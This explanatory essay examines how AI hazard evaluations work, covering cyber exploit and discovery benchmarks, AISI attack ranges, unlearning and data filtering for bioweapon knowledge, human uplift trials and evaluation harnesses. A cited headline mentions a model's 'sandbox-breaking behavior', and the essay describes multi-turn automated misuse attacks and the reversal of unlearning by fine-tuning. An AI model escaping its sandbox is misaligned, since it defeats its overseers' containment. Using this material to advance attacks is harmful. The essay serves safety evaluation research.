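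"Cyber tasks" is also Anthropic's own category, and outsiders don't know where the company draws its boundary. Repairing a memory error and writing a test that reproduces a crash are ordinary programming tasks, but they use most of the skills needed to find a vulnerability. Opus 5 was also trained on public internet text, which includes many detailed write-ups of past attacks, and on synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic says only that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, so the model may still have encountered some.

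The biology results are a rough check on the size explanation. The announcement of Opus 5 mentions no similar restraint in biology training, and on Anthropic's automated tests for biological and chemical weapons the model did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. If Opus 5 trailed at exploits only because it was smaller, it might have trailed in biology too. But Mowshowitz thinks virology tests consist of separate steps that don't need a very large model, whereas an exploit chain does. Either the smaller size or the missing training could explain the results, and Anthropic may have needed both to get the gap it reported.

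The gap did not last long. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and reported in its system card that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic was still leaving cyber tasks out of training at that point, general progress had made up for the missing training within two months. If Anthropic had started to include them, the quick catch-up would suggest that the training had mattered a great deal. Mowshowitz had predicted in July that a smaller model without cyber training would only provide a delay.

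### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Opus 5's uneven results make more sense if hacking is more than one skill. In its study of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (using a known weakness to make the software do something its owner did not allow). An attacker needs both skills, while a defender mainly needs vulnerability discovery.

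Mythos Preview's lead in Epoch AI's tests was mainly in exploits, which most of the tests covered. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every test of finding flaws that Epoch AI found, so it counted the flaws that companies reported in their own products. Across 21 well-known organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after many of the organisations had gained access to Mythos Preview.

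Either a better model or a bigger budget would produce a rise like this. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to companies that joined its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI had its own programme. Someone who pays for ten times as many searches will find more flaws even with last year's model. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to test an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget, which nobody had done with these companies' products.

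Epoch AI found some signs that older models were already good at discovery. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Neither case is decisive, because recognising a flaw in a short extract is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and a program as thoroughly checked as curl may have few flaws left to find.

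The same caution applies to Opus 5's near-tie with Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz. Both models scored on about four fifths of the targets, and the rest may contain flaws that are almost impossible to find in the time allowed. If so, the test would make a good model and a better one look equal. Anthropic also cites the Firefox results as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87% of attempts, against 90% for Mythos 5. But the Firefox test gives the model the crashes at the start, and partial progress means control over one of the processor's registers, an early stage of exploitation.

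A later test did show a difference in how well models discover flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on 1,829 already public flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Mozilla, which had searched Firefox with each new generation of Claude, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what its predecessor had found, though each round had left fewer and subtler flaws behind. It is therefore too early to say that all strong general models are equally good at finding flaws and that only skill at exploiting them sets the most dangerous models apart.

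Finding flaws and writing exploits also support each other. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tested the model, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. If a developer managed to leave out exploit skill, defenders would get a model that still finds many flaws but is worse at identifying which ones matter.

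### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tests a different part of hacking with its cyber ranges, where a model has to get from one machine to the next. The best known is "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

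AISI gave an early version of Opus 5 a budget of 100 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) per attempt, and it finished the first range in 8 of 10 attempts. On a second range with some basic defences, called "Doing Life", it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that only Mythos Preview had completed. AISI concluded that the three models were similarly capable of attacking small, poorly secured networks once they had access.

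On these ranges, the lack of cyber training made no clear difference. One possible reason is that the ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker seldom has to invent a new exploit. The hard part is exploring the network, remembering what was found on each machine, recovering from dead ends and keeping going for many hours. These are the skills developers work hardest to give models meant for long office or programming tasks.

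CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also tests long, multi-stage attacks and Opus 5 did clearly worse on it than Mythos 5. Irregular's scenarios include defensive monitoring and simulated employees, which may require more specialised judgement about how to avoid attention. However, Anthropic's results cover only nine challenges, and AISI made only ten attempts per model on The Last Ones, so neither comparison can reliably show a moderate difference.

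In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company with modern protections and has no deliberately built-in attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

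The range was still easier to attack than a real company of its kind. No security staff responded to the attacks, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake let the models reach the internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security calls both models general-purpose, but OpenAI may still have trained them on cyber tasks. The result is most useful for showing that the work involved forming hypotheses and testing them. That is a large part of any research, so a developer could not remove this ability from a model and still sell it as a scientific assistant.

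### The pace of cyber and software progress

If hacking skill is mostly a by-product of general progress, it should grow about as fast as the skills that produce it. AISI and METR, a non-profit that studies AI autonomy, both measure growth with time horizons. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, such as 80%. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

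AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over roughly the same period, based on METR's results. At these rates, the cyber horizon grows about sixfold in a year and the software horizon about sevenfold.

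The by-product account predicts two rates this close. But they would also be close if developers had trained programming and security separately and put similar effort into each, which is the "contingent" world Epoch AI describes. The trends also follow the strongest models at each date, so they can't show what happens when a developer withholds cyber training from a model.

The cyber estimate is less precise than its comparison with the software estimate suggests. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the METR figure. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not measure by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million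 tokens per task that was meant to keep the results measurable. Cyber skill may have begun to grow faster than general software skill in spring 2026, but AISI's tasks were too short to show whether it did.

### Removing biological knowledge after training

Unlike the Opus comparisons, studies of biological-weapons risk have changed a single model and kept a copy of the original. The early work used unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose specific knowledge. A 2024 paper by Li and colleagues introduced both the WMDP test of weapons knowledge and an unlearning method called representation misdirection.

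A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. The method picks one of the layers and trains the model on two kinds of text at once. When the model reads hazardous text, the training pushes the numbers in that layer towards a fixed random pattern, so that later layers can do nothing useful with them. When it reads ordinary text, the training keeps the numbers close to what the original model would have produced. In short, the training minimises:

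total error = (distance from the random pattern, on hazardous text) + α × (distance from the original model, on ordinary text)

The number α is the weight the researchers give to preserving everything else. A lower value removes more hazardous knowledge but damages the rest of the model more.

In Zephyr‑7B, a small open model, the method cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam used to measure general ability, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Of the knowledge measured above that level, the method removed about five sixths in both hazardous fields and about 3% on the general exam.

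Although WMDP scores track general ability closely across models, a single model could lose most of its WMDP score and remain almost as good, on average, at everything else. But along with the hazardous details, the method removed much of the model's knowledge of two neighbouring subjects, elementary virology and computer security, which medical students and system administrators need. The model kept most of its general biology and computer science.

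The knowledge was also easy to restore. Later in 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al.) showed that a very small amount of further training brought back most of it, even when the training examples had nothing to do with weapons. A model cannot relearn virology from unrelated examples, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only blocked access to it. This may be tolerable if customers can use the model only through the developer's service, because they can't freely change the weights. It is a serious weakness if anyone can download the weights or someone might steal them.

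### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Knowledge that a model never acquired cannot come back so easily. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Some were trained on an unfiltered collection of text, and others on the same collection without the documents most likely to teach someone about biological threats.

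The filter worked in two stages. A list of technical terms was used to flag suspicious documents with little computation, and a small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Filtering is difficult partly because the same fact can appear in a journal article, lecture notes or an exam question. The researchers prompted a language model to turn scientific documents into lectures and multiple-choice exams, which is one way to obtain examples in each form.

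The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering was also much harder to undo than unlearning. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats, the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Someone could still teach a filtered model what it had missed, but they would need enough computing time and would already have to possess enough of the hazardous text.

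*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which Anthropic published in the same month, had a more modest result. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a new model on the rest. It answered 30.8% of questions about these weapons correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on all the text. The two models had nearly the same scores on general knowledge, code and ordinary prose. Anthropic describes the drop on weapons questions as a reduction of a third because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 percentage points above that level, so the experiment could not have shown a large drop.

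Both studies used models far weaker than those whose capabilities now raise concern. A stronger model might work out a missing fact from related ones that the filter left in. It might also learn more from the few hazardous documents that any filter misses. In either case, filtering would be less effective on models capable enough to be dangerous.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data worked better in larger models, the opposite of what one would expect if scale alone defeated filtering. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. This reduced medical knowledge as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other subjects. For their largest model, learning medicine to a given standard took about 7,000 times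 as much computation from the filtered text as from the full text. Even that model was small by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue up to the frontier.

None of these methods stops a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be with a search tool, because the models lacked the stored facts but could still read and reason about them. Filtering therefore works best for facts that are hard to find, and helps less when a determined person can look them up and paste them in.

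### Facts and general skills

Filtering training data works when hazardous text is easy to recognise and contributes little to the model's other abilities. Detailed knowledge about a dangerous pathogen comes close to meeting both conditions. It appears in a limited number of specialised documents with a distinctive vocabulary, and a model trained without them can still write a contract or repair a website. The model also can't easily deduce the missing facts, because they came from laboratory experiments.

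Exploit writing also depends on specialised facts, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory or which tricks defeat a particular defence. A filter could remove many of the documents that explain them. If the training Opus 5 missed would have given it practice in applying such tricks, that may partly explain why it was weaker at exploits than at discovery. Unlearning also worked on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but these are multiple-choice and test only the facts, and Zephyr‑7B could hardly have carried out an attack anyway.

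The rest of the skill is what good programmers use every day. To exploit an unchecked file name, a model has to read code, keep track of what is in memory, notice an assumption the programmer made, try an input, read the error message and try again. If a developer removed all text containing the word "exploit", the model would still learn each of these steps from ordinary debugging. A filter strict enough to prevent that would also remove much of the material that makes the model useful for programming. If the model lacks a fact about a particular browser, it can often find it by experiment when it has the source code and a copy of the program, much as the Astra models did in Zero Energy. A model can't experiment on a biological virus this way unless someone connects it to a laboratory.

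The difference between the two fields therefore comes partly from access to experiments, and it could shrink. It is also smaller at the higher biological threshold. Withholding facts could plausibly keep a model below Anthropic's CB‑1 level, which covers known weapons. A model reaches CB‑2 if it can replace one of the few leading specialists in developing a new weapon. Besides knowing facts, such a specialist plans long projects, judges uncertain results and changes course when something fails. Anthropic expects the greatest biological risks to come from long, autonomous research tasks of this kind, and it saw important limitations in Opus 5 on them. Customers in medicine and chemistry want Anthropic to fix those same limitations.

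## Can a test measure the hazard alone, and does it need to?

If planning experiments and learning from failed attempts are part of what makes a model dangerous, a hazard test will measure those skills, and so will any good test of science or programming. Psychologists have long had the same problem when testing people. For example, a test of mechanical aptitude may measure mostly general intelligence.

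In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Different ways of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and a test of one trait should not merely repeat the results of a test of another (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares the correlations. A virology quiz for language models would pass if its scores correlated more strongly with scores on a practical virology task than with scores on a general knowledge quiz.

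A test can therefore correlate highly with general ability without being faulty, because two traits can really go together. The correlation is a fault if it is higher than the test's correlation with other measures of the trait it is meant to measure. For hazard tests, we have only the first of these correlations. WMDP scores closely followed general capability, but nobody seems to have measured how well they predict how much different models help people in a laboratory.

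Evaluators can still try to measure the hazard more directly, using designs that each control for something different. They can ask only specialist questions, pair harmful tasks with harmless ones, subtract the part of a score that general ability predicts, or run trials with people.

### Asking only about the dangerous subject

Specialist questions control for breadth, because a model can't earn points for history or algebra. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on how much this achieves. It tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most cover ordinary science that an attacker would need as background, and only 304 concern specifically hazardous knowledge.

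The models ranked almost the same on the 304 questions as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The 304 questions make up only 8% of the full set, so the overlap explains little of the agreement. DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro replaced GPT‑5.5 at the top, but its lead of 1.3 percentage points was well within the margin of error. The result mainly concerns chemistry, the subject of 265 of the 304 questions.

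Narrowing the subject did little to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, probably because a model needs ordinary science to answer the specialist questions. Harder questions might do better. To estimate knowledge, Jin and colleagues used item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. For a question with four options:

chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

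A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. If every model's ability is far above the difficulty, they all answer correctly and the question no longer distinguishes them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same theory and found that many biology questions had reached this point. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. But difficult questions still require careful reasoning, so a model that reasons better may improve on them without knowing anything new about weapons.

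### Pairing harmful tasks with harmless ones

A more direct way to control for general skill is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one of equal difficulty. A model might plan how to grow a dangerous virus in one task and a harmless virus in the other. Both tasks require ordering steps and noticing mistakes, so the difference in scores should reflect whatever is specific to the dangerous virus.

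Suppose a model completes 70% of the harmless tasks and 50% of the harmful ones. The 20-point gap could mean that the model lacks specialised facts, that it refused some of the harmful tasks, or that those tasks were harder. Evaluators can check the difficulty by timing human experts on both sets. If they instead choose the pairs so that a group of existing models does equally well on both, the average gap for that group is zero by construction. The gap can then show only how a new model differs from the group.

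Even if every hazardous task were perfectly matched with a harmless one, the gap between the two scores would be unsuitable for a capability threshold. The gap is zero for a model that completes 95% of both sets and for a model that completes 5% of both, because the comparison cancels out the general skill that an attacker would also use.

Pairs of harmful and harmless tasks are more useful for checking whether a developer has removed a particular skill. If a model trained on filtered data did much worse on the harmful tasks than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, but just as well on the harmless ones, the filter would have worked as intended.

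### Ability and willingness

A model that refuses a harmful task can score the same as one that cannot do it. Jin and colleagues therefore measured knowledge, resistance to misuse and severity of output separately. To test resistance, they used an automated attacker to take each model through 298 scenarios, each beginning with a plausible work request and becoming more harmful over five rounds. To test severity, they asked 200 open-ended questions and used another language model to judge how complete and usable the answers were. Only answers in which the model complied counted towards severity, so they also reported how often each model gave no such answer.

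The rank correlations were 0.56 between knowledge and resistance, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between resistance and severity. With 12 models, none of these is statistically reliable. The individual results are easier to interpret. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek‑V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek‑V3 scored 60.2.

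Much of that gap may come from a filter outside the model. Opus 4's service returned nothing in 68% of turns, and the researchers counted each empty response as a successful refusal. In the 76 scenarios with no empty responses, Opus 4 scored 69.4. That isn't a fair estimate of the model alone either, since the filter may have let through the milder scenarios. But the distinction between the model and the filter matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

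Severity varied much less, from 69 to 78 out of 100. Three human experts scored a sample of the answers about 18 points lower than the automated judge did, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating absolute danger.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with actions instead of answers when they studied agents that operate a phone. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, they collected 700 moments at which the agent's next action matters for safety. In one, the user wants to download a song and a page appears that requires payment. The agent can ask the user first (safe), pay (unsafe), or do something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere.

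Across eight agents, success at ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with taking a relevant action, whether safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe action when the agent took a relevant one. The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe one in only 19.0% and did nothing relevant in the other 71.5%. Removing the screenshots from a subset of the cases also made agents look safer. On average, unsafe actions fell from 13% to 4% because the agents failed to act at all in 77% of cases, up from 35%.

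The correlation of 0.239 depends heavily on AutoGLM. Recalculating it from the published results for the other seven agents gives 0.71, while the correlation with taking a relevant action falls to 0.79. A comparison of two agents with similar ability is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 each completed about 53% of the ordinary tasks, although Claude's score was based on a more lenient rule for judging clicks. When they took a relevant action, Claude chose the safe one 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

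These agents handled payments and permissions in Chinese apps, not weapons, but the study is relevant to hazard tests because it shows how easily inability can be mistaken for caution. For a capability threshold, the concern is the opposite mistake, taking refusal for inability. A low score is much less reassuring if the model could do the task but refused than if it could not do it, because users may find a way around the refusal.

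### Subtracting what general ability predicts

Keeping ability apart from willingness still leaves hazardous ability mixed with general ability. A developer could try to separate those two by arithmetic. It would test many models on both, fit a line that predicts the hazard score from general ability, and see how far each model lies above or below it. Suppose the line is:

predicted hazard = 10 + 0.6 × general ability

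Two imaginary models then compare as follows.

| | General ability | Predicted hazard | Measured hazard | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Model B | 60 | 46 | 56 | +10 |

An absolute cut-off at a hazard score of 60 flags only A. A cut-off on the remainder, at 5 for instance, flags only B.

The remainder is also a noisy measure. If hazard and general ability scores correlate at 0.875, general ability accounts for about 77% of the variation in hazard scores (0.875²), which leaves 23%. Suppose chance errors, such as lucky guesses, make up 10% of the variation in each test. The errors in the hazard test contribute 10 of the 23 percentage points, and the errors in the general test contribute almost 8 more because the subtraction carries them over. About three quarters of the variation in the remainder would be noise. Halving the errors in both tests would still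 leave more than a third of it as noise. B's 10 points might shrink considerably on a retest.

### Why the level should decide

Even a perfectly accurate remainder would be the wrong basis for a capability threshold. A scores 12 points higher than B, so it would give more help to someone planning an attack, whether its skill came from special training or from general scientific ability. Similarly, to find out who can reach a high shelf, we would measure people's reach without subtracting the part that their height predicts.

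The remainder also gives strange results as models improve. A model with a general ability of 140 and a hazard score of 94 would lie on the line. A cut-off on the remainder would never flag that model or any later one on the line, however dangerous it was. If every developer added hacking exercises to its training and the whole line rose by 10 points, B's remainder would drop to zero even though B had not changed.

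A developer could make a model more dangerous while reducing its remainder. If B's general ability rose from 60 to 80 and its hazard score from 56 to 60, B would reach the absolute cut-off, but its remainder would fall from 10 to 2.

But once a developer has decided that a model is too dangerous for ordinary release, knowing where the hazard comes from helps the developer decide what to do. If B's extra 10 points come from a collection of virology papers, the developer could remove the papers and lose little else. A's score is about what its general ability predicts, so removing specialist text might not lower it much. The developer would probably have to control who uses A and monitor what they do with it.

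The source of the hazard also affects how much a filter disrupts harmless users. Filtering a narrow set of virology questions might be enough for B, and a programmer would never notice it. But if a model is dangerous because it is good at debugging and planning, a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also disrupt many harmless users' work.

The line also helps with forecasting. It predicts that a typical model will reach a hazard score of 60 at a general ability of about 83. If B stays 10 points above the line, it will reach that score at about 67, only 7 points above its present general ability. A developer that looked only at the absolute scores would know that B was below the cut-off, but not that a small general improvement could push it over.

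A threshold could reasonably use the remainder too, because a hazard score is only a stand-in for danger, and 60 points may not mean the same thing for every model. Many of A's 68 points may come from careful reading and ruling out implausible answers, while B's 56 may come from knowledge of how laboratory work goes wrong. B might then be more useful to an attacker despite its lower score. An absolute cut-off at 60 would restrict A and its many harmless users because of A's test-taking skill, and leave B unrestricted.

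Other strong general models would presumably pass the cut-off for the same reason as A, so the hazard test would add little to a general benchmark. Restricting any one of these models would also achieve little if attackers could use another. But B's special skill might not be available in any other model, and its developer may have chosen to train B for it.

The availability of other models is a reason to apply the same rule to all of them, since each developer could otherwise justify its own model by pointing to the others. The argument about exam skill is harder to answer and gives good reason to distrust the hazard score, but subtracting general ability is a crude remedy. It removes credit for ruling out wrong answers, but also for planning an experiment or finding out why it failed, which an attacker would need to do. A better remedy is a test that rewards only what would help someone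 in practice.

### Trials with people

A trial with people comes closest to measuring the hazard alone. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, so differences in talent, motivation and experience should even out between the groups. Any remaining difference in results is due to the model or to chance. But the trial measures uplift from any source and doesn't separate hazardous skill from general ability, since a model that is better at everything should also be a better laboratory assistant.

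*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The participants were 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, recruited in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

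Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless stand-in that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

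The main outcome was success at the three core tasks in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

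So few people completed the core sequence that the main comparison is not very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that a novice with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so some real help seems likely, but a very large effect from these models, used in this way, seems unlikely.

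### What a quiz leaves out

Quiz scores from the same period would have suggested much more help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's participants had access to o3.

An expert writes a quiz question in the correct technical terms and includes the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. The novice then has to carry out the advice by hand, wait several days for the result and decide what to change, and a quiz doesn't test any of these steps.

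The trial showed several of these difficulties. Four in ten participants in the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photo of the cells could have helped a model diagnose the problem. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

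Novices did not get the full benefit of the models even when the tasks involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models, also mostly from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

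The factor of 4.16 is not directly comparable with the 1.4 from the laboratory. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could not have raised the success rate there by more than a factor of 1.8. But other figures also show a gap between a model's own score and what a novice achieves with it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and novices with models averaged 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, though part of the gap is due to their being newer than the models the novices used.

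A developer that sets a threshold on the model's own score will therefore probably overestimate what novices can do with the model today. Whether that is too cautious depends on how quickly people learn to use models well, and on whether models become easier to use without skilful prompting.

### Would newer models help more?

The trial's modest result could mean that laboratory work depends on practical skill no model can supply, or that the models of 2025 gave poor advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They concentrated on the DNA task. Its first step, choosing the right pieces from a collection and the right method of joining them, needs no manual skill.

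According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces. But many had asked for several pieces at once and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 60 completed the task, which is about a fifth of the 56 who requested the correct pieces but 41% of the 29 who used them with the right method.

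The models frequently gave wrong advice on this step. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If so, general progress would remove one obstacle, and a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. However, the 41% may understate how hard the practical part is, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

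Mak, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, also questions how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow human cells within eight weeks. But very few of them completed the whole core sequence, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

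Nobody seems to have published a hands-on trial with models from 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes uplift trials on virology protocols and catastrophic biology scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, versus 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that better models lead to better plans, but a written protocol can't show whether its author could carry it out.

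Laboratory trials will probably continue to lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues finished their eight-week trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial gives one result for all the models combined. It cannot show whether a model with a higher quiz score gives more help, which is the comparison that Campbell and Fiske's check requires.

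Repeating the trial with current models would still be valuable, because the result could change how seriously people take the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

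## What else changes the score?

Laboratory trials take months, so developers mostly judge new models by automated tests. The scores depend on the model's ability and on how evaluators run the test. Evaluators choose the software around the model, how much computation it may use, and how to count refusals and broken rules. Any of these choices, or a fault in the tasks, can change the score a lot.

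### The software around the model

A language model only takes in and produces text or similar data. For a test with many steps, evaluators need a program, called a harness, that gives the model the task, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A poor harness makes a model look less able than it is.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can change a score. It measures general reasoning, but any hazard test with many steps also needs a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports top scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in two different harnesses. The lower score came from the "Standard" harness, which treats every company's models alike and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The "Provider Adapter" harness used features that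 OpenAI had designed for its models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed a long history into a summary.

Evaluators can also set how much a model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting. In the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". An evaluator who had only the Standard harness and set reasoning to maximum might have thought the resulting score was the best Astra could do.

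OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the problem with the older GPT‑5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in its own models scoring well, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

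The right harness depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they want to compare models, all the models need the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%.

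For judging how dangerous a model is, the best available harness is more relevant than a standard one, because attackers can use whatever works. The result is still only a lower bound, since someone may build a better harness after the model's release. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness.

Evaluators also decide how many answers a model may submit and whether to tell it which ones are wrong. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Further attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when they were not.

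Elicitation can be too generous as well as too weak. Hackers usually see at once whether an exploit works, so immediate feedback is realistic in many cyber tests. But laboratory results can take days, so a biology test that corrects the model after each answer gives it help that a real user could not give.

### How much computation the model may use

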